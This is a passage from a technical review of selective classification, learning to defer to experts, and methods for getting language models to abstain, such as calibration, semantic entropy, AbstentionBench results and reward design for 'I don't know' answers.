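Calibration does not help much either, because it will not fix a weak ranking of cases by confidence. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's scores by the same constant before the softmax, which makes its confidence less extreme. With two classes, this never changes the order of cases by confidence, so the system answers the same cases at any given coverage. With more classes, the order can change slightly. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling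 made confidence much more accurate but left the gap about the same. A hospital that sets its threshold by weighing errors against abstentions still needs calibrated confidence.

A deep ensemble, in this case five separately trained networks whose outputs were averaged, did reduce the gap. An image on which the five disagree gets a lower confidence even if each network's own confidence is high. The drawback is that it takes five times as much computing as a single network.

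To test whether a better ranking is possible, Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small second network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal activity. If this network predicts mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence score does, the classifier contains information about its errors that the score leaves out. The second network was barely better on CIFAR-10 but considerably better on CIFAR-100 and a collection of car photographs, except with the ensemble. This may be why results on new rejectors vary so much, since on an easy data set the plain threshold already uses most of the available information.

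The same pattern appears in a preliminary test on language models. Google's Gemma 3 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the softmax response on the first word of each answer as its confidence. The gap depended far more on the quality of the questions than on the size of the model. Its average over all levels of coverage was 0.107 for the version with 4 billion weights and 0.082 for the one with 12 billion. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the quarter with the least reliable answers.

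### Learning to defer

All of these designs assign a fixed penalty to a rejected case. With deferral, the penalty depends on how well the person who takes over handles cases of that kind. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a program that is unreliable on a rare, unpigmented form of the skin cancer melanoma. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the program should answer despite its uncertainty.

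Madras and colleagues train the program on the errors of the whole system, counting the program's loss when it answers and the person's loss when it defers. The penalty for deferring therefore varies from case to case instead of being a fixed $d$. If the person is equally reliable on every case, this method is the same as training with a fixed $d$.

To test the idea, the researchers simulated the human decision-makers. One task was to predict which defendants in a set of American criminal records would reoffend. The simulated person was more accurate than the program, with an error rate of 24% against 29%. The researchers then reversed 30% of the person's decisions about younger defendants, which made the person less accurate overall than the program. A program trained to defer learned to pass the person more of the older defendants' cases and fewer of the younger ones', and the combination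 was more accurate than either alone. The simulation was a crude stand-in for human expertise, because the simulated person was given information about which defendants went on to commit violent crimes, which is part of what it was supposed to predict.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best rule when the only cost is an error. The system should defer if

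$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \le P(\text{expert is right} \mid x).$$

This rule replaces the fixed threshold $1-d$ in Chow's rule with the expert's chance of being right on that case. They also found a surrogate loss that leads to this rule for any number of classes. They report that earlier researchers had shown that the surrogates of Cortes and colleagues cannot be extended beyond two classes and still lead to the best rule, and had found that simple baselines could beat those surrogates in practice.

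The new surrogate treats "defer" as one more class. The network has a softmax output $q_y$ for each real class and another, $q_\perp$, for deferring. The loss on a training example is

$$-\log q_y - \mathbf{1}[\text{expert was right}]\,\log q_\perp,$$

where $y$ is the true class. The first term rewards the network for giving the true class a high output. The second rewards it for a high "defer" output on cases that the expert gets right. Suppose that a film has a 70% chance of showing a fracture and that the radiologist has a 90% chance of reading it correctly. The loss is lowest when the three outputs are in the proportions 0.7 for "fracture", 0.3 for "no fracture" and 0.9 for "defer". After division by their total of 1.9, they are 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47. "Defer" is the largest, so the film goes to the radiologist.

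A developer could also train one model to estimate the program's chance of being right and another to estimate the expert's, and compare the estimates. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this wastes the program's capacity. If the expert is excellent on one kind of case, a small program should use its capacity on the other kinds, which it cannot learn to do if it is trained without regard to the expert.

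They compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 images that crowdworkers had labelled, with a simulated "expert" that reproduced the mistakes of an average worker and was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system was 96.3% accurate overall. The system that compared two confidences was 95.1% accurate, which is no better than the expert alone. Joint training raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, but it sent 48% of the images to the expert instead of 21%. A company that pays by the image might not want that trade, and the rule leaves out the cost of the expert's time unless the developer adds it.

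More recent work drops the assumption of a single, fixed expert. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) study systems that choose among several experts, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who change over time.

### What theory can guarantee

Under strong assumptions, a system that may abstain can avoid all errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the case where every label is correct and one of the candidate classifiers is always right. The system keeps every candidate that fits the training examples and answers only when they all agree. The classifier that is always right is never discarded, so a unanimous answer must be correct.

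For example, suppose a case is positive if a measurement reaches an unknown cut-off, a whole number between 1 and 100. The training data include a negative case at 40 and a positive one at 47, with nothing in between. The cut-off must therefore lie between 41 and 47. The system can safely answer for measurements up to 40 or from 47 upwards, and should abstain on those from 41 to 46. More examples will narrow this range. As *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) summarises the result, coverage approaches 100% as the sample grows, provided the number of candidates is finite.

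Real labels contain errors, and the true rule is rarely among the candidates. Wiener and El-Yaniv's *Agnostic Selective Classification* extends the theory to this situation with the more modest aim of matching the best candidate on every case the system answers, even when that candidate is wrong. The share of cases the system declines shrinks as the data grow. The exact method requires finding the candidate with the fewest training errors, which can take too much computing to be practical, so the experiments used an approximation.

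These results assume that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *Beyond Perturbations*. Their test cases can be anything, including examples chosen by an adversary who knows exactly how the system works. The system sees the whole batch, without labels, before it answers any of them. It is then guaranteed to make few errors on the test cases and to reject few cases of the kind it was trained on, provided that the true rule belongs to a known and reasonably simple family.

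The guarantees do not specify how many of the unfamiliar cases the system will answer. The sleep-stage classifier trained on adults could meet them by declining every recording from a child. *Beyond Perturbations* describes its guarantees as the first for arbitrary test data, even for very simple rules such as "positive between two points on a line". *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that abstention is needed because, without some assumption about how the data will change, no system can be reliable if it has to answer every case. It also describes a later approach in which the system may reject a whole batch of test data instead of individual cases.

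Conformal prediction gives another kind of guarantee by letting a classifier output a set of labels. Suppose the hospital has 999 films with confirmed diagnoses that the program did not train on. For each film, it computes 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the true label, so the number is high when the program was badly wrong. It sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 900th as a cut-off. For a new film, the program computes the same number for every possible label and outputs the labels whose numbers are at or below the cut-off. If the new film comes from the same source as the others, its true label's number is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the order, so the set will contain the true label at least 90% of the time. This works even if the program's probabilities are poor, although the sets may be too large to be useful.

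A set that contains both "fracture" and "no fracture" amounts to an abstention. But the 90% guarantee applies to all films, including those with both labels, which cannot count as errors. If 600 out of 1,000 films get both labels, all 100 permitted errors could fall among the other 400, for a selective risk of 25%. A hospital that wants to limit errors among its definite answers needs a method that controls that rate directly. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure does this, and *Knowing When to Quit* mentions newer conformal methods that do the same for any model.

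### Data unlike the training set

Most of these guarantees no longer hold when the data change, and much of the practical benefit is lost too. This is partly because softmax outputs must add up to 1 over the classes the network knows. A network trained on cats and dogs therefore has to divide all of its confidence between "cat" and "dog" even when it gets a picture of a bicycle, and the calculation doesn't ensure an even split.

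Rabanser and Papernot measured the effect on two sets of images. The first was CIFAR-10 images corrupted with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. The second was tissue images for cancer detection, with test data from a different hospital system than the training data. As the damage to the CIFAR-10 images got worse, the classifier's accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below that of an ideal rejector. A gap also appeared on the tissue images from the other hospital system. The classifiers made more mistakes and also became worse at telling which answers were mistakes, so the rejector was least dependable when people would most need it.

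Missing evidence can cause the same trouble. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on questions about videos and then removed two thirds of the frames. The model's confidence changed only modestly. Its confidence scores still ranked the answers sensibly, so the ranking alone would not have shown that the threshold no longer corresponded to the same amount of evidence. The paper recommends that systems check how much evidence they have as well as how confident they are.

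Another remedy is to measure how far a case is from the training examples, as the sleep-stage rejector did. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* cites 2025 work by Heng and Soh, who combined such a distance with the network's scores and found that abstention was more reliable when the data differed from the training data. A hospital that buys a new scanner can also collect a new sample of confirmed films and use it to reset the threshold. This restores the guarantee for the new scanner, but someone must first notice that the films are different.

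### Unequal effects on groups

A rejector can make a system less fair. Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstention can widen the difference in accuracy between groups of cases even as overall accuracy rises. They call this an "insidious failure mode" because the system seems to work well unless someone checks each group separately.

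*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey that covers this work, links the problem to spurious correlations, patterns that hold for most of the training data but have nothing to do with the right answer. Suppose most of the hospital's fracture films come from the emergency department's scanner, and the program has learned to recognise that scanner's markings. It will give wrong answers about fractures with high confidence on films from other scanners. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

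| | Films | Wrong, no abstention | Films answered with a threshold | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical films | 900 | 90 (10%) | 750 | 25 (3.3%) |
| Fractures from other scanners | 100 | 40 (40%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| All films | 1,000 | 130 (13%) | 800 | 55 (6.9%) |

The threshold nearly halves the overall error rate. But for the small group, it removes 40 correct labels and only 10 wrong ones, because the program was most confident where it relied on the markings. The gap in error rates between the groups grows from 30 percentage points to nearly 57.

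Whether this happens depends on how confidence is distributed within each group. Jones and colleagues found that abstention can work well if the classifier is equally accurate on all groups before it starts to abstain. Training it to reduce the error of the worst-performing group can bring it closer to equal accuracy, although this usually requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. The study covered only accuracy on the answered cases, not the downsides of abstaining or whether it is fair for one group to get fewer answers than another.

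Deferring difficult cases to an unbiased person does not necessarily make a system less biased. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When the system deferred to whichever of the two was more confident, the difference rose to 0.449, about twice that of the classifier alone. It fell to 0.151 when the expert was replaced with one who made more mistakes on tweets that were not in African-American English. Their joint training method did not do significantly better than comparing confidences.

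## Can a language model tell when it does not know?

A classifier's softmax response may be unreliable, but it refers to a label, while a language model's probabilities refer to the next word. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, points out that a model's answer can be any length and that many wordings can have the same meaning. The probability of one wording therefore mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it. An open question also has no fixed list of possible answers to compare, such as "fracture" and "no fracture".

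Some questions have no right answer, like the one about a dog's dose of prednisone that left out the dog's weight. *Knowing When to Quit* treats such gaps in a question as a separate problem from gaps in a model's knowledge. When a question has an answer, researchers look for a signal that is lower if the model gets it wrong, so that a rejector can use it. They mostly test models on unanswerable questions by counting how often the model declines.

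### Word probabilities, self-checks and stated confidence

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gives to its own words. Suppose a model puts all its probability on Paris as the capital of France, but splits it between "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.3) and "France's capital is Paris" (0.2). The likeliest wording has a probability of only 0.5, even though every wording names the same city. Long answers also look less likely than short ones, because each extra word multiplies the total by a number below 1. Ten words with a probability of 0.9 each come to 0.35. The usual correction is to average over the $N$ tokens of the answer:

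$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1},x)\right),$$

where $x$ is the question and $s_i$ is the $i$-th token. For the ten-word answer this gives 0.9. It corrects for length but does nothing about the different wordings.

Developers can also have the model check its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, work from the AI company Anthropic, had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. The signal, P(True), comes from the probability of "True" as the next word, not from anything the model writes. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compute it from the model's raw scores for the two words:

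$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{True}}}}{e^{z_{\text{True}}} + e^{z_{\text{False}}}}.$$

Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, they asked models for P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct, which turns each question into a two-class problem. The results were encouraging. They also trained models to predict P(IK), short for "I know", the probability of answering a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. P(IK) rose, as it should, when the prompt contained a relevant document or a hint, but its calibration was weak on kinds of task not included in training.

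Users of commercial chatbots often cannot see these probabilities, but they can ask the model to state its confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes several ways to do this. In one, the model lists several candidate answers and divides a total of 1 among them and "none of the above", for example 0.62 for Paris, 0.18 for London, 0.05 for Berlin and 0.15 for none of them. Dividing the total may make the model less overconfident about its first choice. However, any stated confidence may reflect a writing style the model picked up in training, and it can change with the wording of the prompt.

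### Agreement and semantic entropy

A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If the answers keep changing, at least some of them must be wrong. One measure of confidence is therefore the share of repeated answers that agree. This is easy to calculate for multiple-choice questions, but with free text someone has to decide which answers count as the same.

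Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes that judgement. The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

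$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, scaled so that the groups add up to 1. If the probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group works about as well.

For example, suppose a model answers the question "Where was the composer born?" five times:

1. "Lyon"
2. "In Lyon"
3. "The composer was born in Lyon"
4. "Paris"
5. "Marseille"

No two answers have the same wording, so an entropy computed over wordings would be $\ln 5$, or 1.61, the highest possible for five answers. Grouping by meaning gives shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and

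$$SE = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95.$$

If all five answers had named Lyon, the semantic entropy would be 0. If the last two had both been "Paris", it would be 0.67. The share of answers naming Lyon would still be 60% in that second case, so semantic entropy also depends on how scattered the other answers are. A system could abstain whenever the entropy exceeds some threshold.

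The method is meant for errors that vary from one attempt to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time, the entropy is 0 and the method misses the error. The method can also group answers incorrectly. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method put these in different groups and flagged a confabulation, though the answers did not conflict.

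Checking a whole paragraph takes more steps, because two versions of a biography can differ by covering different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people and split the text into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Averaging the entropy of the answers across each claim's questions identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, but it took many more calls to the model.

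### How well the signals rank and predict errors

Researchers usually measure ranking by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy over wordings. They used open-weight models from 2023, which anyone can download. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller today.

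They also tested a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and predicts whether the answer will be right. The probe scored 0.69, and it did worse on questions from a different source than its training examples. Unlike semantic entropy, a probe has to be trained on answers marked right or wrong.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to semantic entropy. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), it had an AUROC of 0.70 on one data set, against 0.68 for the probability of the answer's words and 0.58 for stated confidence. On another data set it scored 0.46, which was no better than chance given the margin of error. Almost every answer there was wrong, so there were few correct answers to distinguish from wrong ones. All three signals were badly calibrated even on the first data set, where the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 52 to 66 percentage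 points. Poor calibration is unsurprising for semantic entropy, because entropy is not a probability and someone has to choose how to convert it into one.

The simple share of answers that agree may be the best calibrated signal. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) compared four signals across 20 models on science questions, some of them multiple-choice, and found that agreement was reliable but required a lot of computation. Stated confidence was unstable. Word probabilities were largely uninformative, because training models to follow instructions had pushed the probabilities towards the extremes. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's text, and none was best on every model and data set. Methods that weigh several candidate answers against each other generally did well, as did combinations of different signals.

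Recalibrating a signal on one set of questions does not make it accurate on another. Terven and colleagues calibrated P(True) for the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on 500 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and had the system answer only when its confidence was above 0.65. If the calibration held, at least 65% of those answers would be right. The system got 77% right on new TriviaQA questions, but only 37% on NQ-Open, which consists of questions people typed into Google. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well on NQ-Open, with an AUROC of 0.65 instead of 0.78. Some of the answers counted as errors were correct, because the automatic marker accepted only listed answers. In a sample of 150 responses from both data sets, a reviewer found 40 correct answers that the marker had rejected. Even so, a company whose users start asking different questions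 would need to recalibrate on a new sample of checked answers.

### The "can't answer" circuit

Chatbots sometimes say "I don't know" without anyone computing a signal or setting a threshold. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a rhyme. They traced how the features affected each other in the copy, then strengthened or suppressed them in the real model to see whether its output changed as expected.

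Researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name unfamiliar to the model. When the model was simply continuing a text, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. Tracing the model's internal features suggested that a group of "can't answer" features is on by default in any chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and features for known people and known answers suppress it. For Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

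A model can hallucinate when a familiar name suppresses its "can't answer" features but it lacks the particular fact. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less familiar name and one of the study's authors. In these examples, the features seem to track whether the model recognises the person rather than whether it can answer the question.

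This is probably only part of the mechanism. The researchers had to change the features by much more than their normal range to get these effects, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. They also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The study does not establish that other models work the same way.

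### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench*, the test by Kirichenko and colleagues, combines 20 data sets that contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind | Why there is no definite answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established the answer | What was the first word ever spoken? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
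| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is top of the league this week? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | Is it better to live by the sea or in the mountains? |
| Underspecified context | The material supplied lacks a necessary fact | Anna had some apples and bought 4 more. How many has she now? |
| Underspecified intent | The question has several possible meanings | Who is the prime minister? |

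For some of the maths and science questions, the researchers took an ordinary problem and deleted everything before the final question. The benchmark covers some kinds of question much more than others. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) counts thirteen of the benchmark's parts as underspecified context. An average over the whole benchmark therefore depends heavily on whether a model responds to missing information in a prompt, and less on whether it invents facts it never learned.

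Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Llama's average recall hardly changed between the version with 8 billion weights and the one with 405 billion. Higher accuracy did not reliably come with better abstention.

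Developers train reasoning models to write out their working before giving a final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Reasoning training improved accuracy but reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in maths and science, the subjects the training had emphasised. Giving one reasoning model, s1.1, more room to reason made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

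The reasoning often contained expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in training favour definite answers. They found some support in Tülu, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the stage that used reinforcement learning on checkable answers. However, Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, notes that the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, a small basis for a claim about reasoning models in general.

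### Do reasoning models still abstain less?

Newer studies mostly find the same pattern, at least in small open-weight models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to abstain if so, but every reasoning model was still worse at abstaining than at answering. Overall, the ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, a result that came from four of the six pairs.

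The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than people, although the human comparison used only 24 questions and 83 participants. The participants had seen examples of answerable and unanswerable questions beforehand, and they took about as long on one kind as on the other. The models usually wrote at least as much on the unanswerable questions, even though they mentioned the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning.

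Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, measured how often a model answers a question after its own reasoning has identified a problem with it. One of their unanswerable problems asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the rate only for the minutes after the sixteenth. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, solved 91% of the answerable problems in their tests but declined only 47% of the unanswerable ones. Its reasoning explicitly identified a problem with the question in nearly four out of five unanswerable cases. In 43% of those cases, or about a third of all the unanswerable ones, it still gave an unsupported answer, often after assuming a value for the missing number.

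The share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose to 75% when it was given a two-sentence instruction to abstain from them. Li and Gu also trained probes that distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones with an average AUROC of 0.96. The information was therefore available inside the model, and much of the failure was in how the model used it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about other reasoning models.

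This may not carry over to facts that a model never learned. Anyone reading the question can see that a call rate is missing, but nothing in "Who designed this bridge?" shows whether the answer was in the training data. Li and Gu expect their method to fail on subtle factual errors that leave no sign of uncertainty inside the model. Researchers also dispute how much extra information probes can find, and *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers its title question with "Mostly Not".

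Ravikumar argues that reasoning training teaches a general habit of always producing an answer. The main evidence is an experiment by Yin and colleagues, in which training a model on school maths, without any tools, made it more likely to call software tools that were not available. The explanation fits the results on missing information, but Ravikumar's paper reports no new experiments. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that larger models and stronger reasoners were not consistently better on unanswerable questions, and that a model with 3 billion weights could compete with much larger ones after being trained to abstain.

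Leading commercial models do better on at least one test. *SAGE-QA* (2026) used 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, in which a model must answer from a short passage that sometimes doesn't contain the answer. The frontier models, including versions of Claude and Gemini, wrongly answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 29% to 51% for open-weight models without extra training for the task. Gemini answered 138 more of the unanswerable questions than Claude did, while the two declined answerable questions at similar rates.

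SQuAD 2.0 is a fairly easy case, because the model can check whether the passage contains the answer. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, since the commercial models differ from the open-weight ones in many other ways. The direct comparisons by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Tsvilodub and colleagues cover models with at most 70 billion weights, so it is uncertain whether reasoning training still reduces abstention in the largest models of late 2026.

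## How are language models trained to say "I don't know"?

Language models often give an answer despite some internal sign that it is wrong. Developers have tried to change this by fine-tuning models on examples in which the reply is "I don't know", or by using reinforcement learning with separate scores for right answers, wrong answers and declining to answer.

### Learning from examples

Examples that teach a model to say "I don't know" must be based on what that model knows, because a question that one model should decline may be easy for another. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had the model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. They then trained it on the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if the two matched, or "I am unsure" if they differed. In a variant, which the later studies described below use, an admission of ignorance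 replaces the answer to questions the model got wrong.

The rationale is that a model learns nearly all its facts in pretraining, so fine-tuning it on answers it never learned mostly teaches it to produce something that looks like an answer. Zhang and colleagues scored models out of 100 on how well their confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On MMLU questions, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 after R-Tuning and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 59.1 and 58.2, and on a set of questions from unfamiliar subjects it did worse with R-Tuning than without it.

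Labeling a question as unknown whenever the model answers it wrong can easily teach over-abstention. If a model would get a question right six times in ten, a single attempt has a 40% chance of marking it as unknown, and the model then learns to decline a question it usually gets right. The labels also stay fixed while fine-tuning changes what the model can do. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes over-abstention to similar conflicts in the training data. Its method considers the model's certainty as well as its correctness, and uses a rehearsal run to see how the model's knowledge shifts during training. A model that fails most of the training questions can also learn to over-abstain, because most of its examples end in "I don't know" and it can fit them fairly well by declining nearly everything.

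Stricter labels do not necessarily help. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model try each question 256 times and marked the question as unknown only if every attempt failed. The labels came from factual questions, but fine-tuning on them made the model decline maths problems too. It declined 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths, and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before fine-tuning.

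### A score for declining

Suppose that in reinforcement learning a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $L$ and declining earns $r$, which may be negative. If the probability of being correct is $p$, answering pays when

$$p - L(1-p) > r, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{r+L}{1+L}.$$

When declining earns no reward ($r = 0$), the threshold is $L/(1+L)$. With an error penalty of $L = 1$, a reward of 0.3 for declining raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65, and a reward of −0.5 lowers it to 0.25. Reasoning training usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so $L$, $r$ and the threshold are all zero.

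The model doesn't need to calculate $p$ for this to work. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization, in which the model replies to the same question several times. Training makes a reply more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. Suppose two of eight replies are correct, five are wrong and one is "I don't know".

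| Reply | Right-or-wrong score | Compared with the mean (0.25) | Three-way score | Compared with the mean (−0.375) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (two) | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.375 |
| Wrong (five) | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.625 |
| "I don't know" (one) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.375 |

The right-or-wrong reward gives abstentions and wrong answers the same score, 0, so training discourages them equally. Since 0 is the lowest possible score, an abstention can never score above its group's mean. Training makes abstention less likely whenever another reply in the group is correct, and does nothing when all the replies score 0. Over thousands of questions, these reductions accumulate with no increases to offset them.

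The three-way reward encourages the abstention here because only two of the seven answers were right, a success rate of 29%, which is below the 50% threshold. If five had been right and two wrong, the mean reward would have been +0.375 and training would have discouraged the abstention. For each question, training therefore uses the group's success rate in place of $p$.

Correct answers gain the most under either reward, so abstention may become less common as the model gets better at the question, even if it starts out above the mean. During training, Wei and colleagues saw this decline in groups with at least one correct reply, but abstention rose in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions.

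### The "hallucination tax"

By this arithmetic, ordinary reinforcement training should wear away whatever tendency to abstain a model starts with. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open-weight models on competition maths with the right-or-wrong reward and tested them on questions that have no answer. After training, all four declined to answer less often on all three test sets, as predicted. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, went from declining 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems to 8%.

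Many of the unanswerable problems came from deleting a fact from an ordinary problem. In one example, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The deleted fact is that the numbers start at 1. Without it, many answers are possible, but a model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

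Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. After this training, the Qwen model declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a harder competition. A smaller model with 1.5 billion weights hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training problems.

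The repaired model also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable questions about facts, such as where all the aliens are. This may not show that the skill transferred from maths, because every answerable question in the tests was a maths problem, and the model might have declined ordinary factual questions too. The model was learning to spot faulty questions, but it had no incentive to admit ignorance about sound ones, because a wrong answer and an unjustified "I don't know" both still scored 0 on answerable problems. Guessing therefore remained the best policy for a hard problem that does have an answer.

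### What the three-way reward achieves

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used the rewards in the table above, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same model with −1 for declining too, which brings the threshold back to zero. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult:

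| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| "I don't know" labels (R-Tuning) | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The model trained with the three-way reward gave 3.7 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but also 20 fewer wrong ones. On a subset so hard that almost no method got anything right, it declined 84.5% of the questions. It also generalised to school maths far better than the model trained on labels, declining only 2.7% of GSM8K problems and solving 84.6%.

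The researchers also tried rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 for declining and concluded that 0 was best. But they judged the models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which counts an abstention as 0, as the neutral reward does. If each abstention is instead worth half a point, the model trained with 0.5 scores slightly higher than the neutral one, with 51.6 points per hundred questions against 49.2. The neutral model still scores highest when an abstention is worth −0.5. The right reward depends on what an abstention is worth to the system's users, as with Chow's rule.

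On MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several steps of reasoning from one fact to the next, both models that Wei and colleagues trained gave more wrong answers than right ones, with or without documents to consult. They would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Setting the penalty

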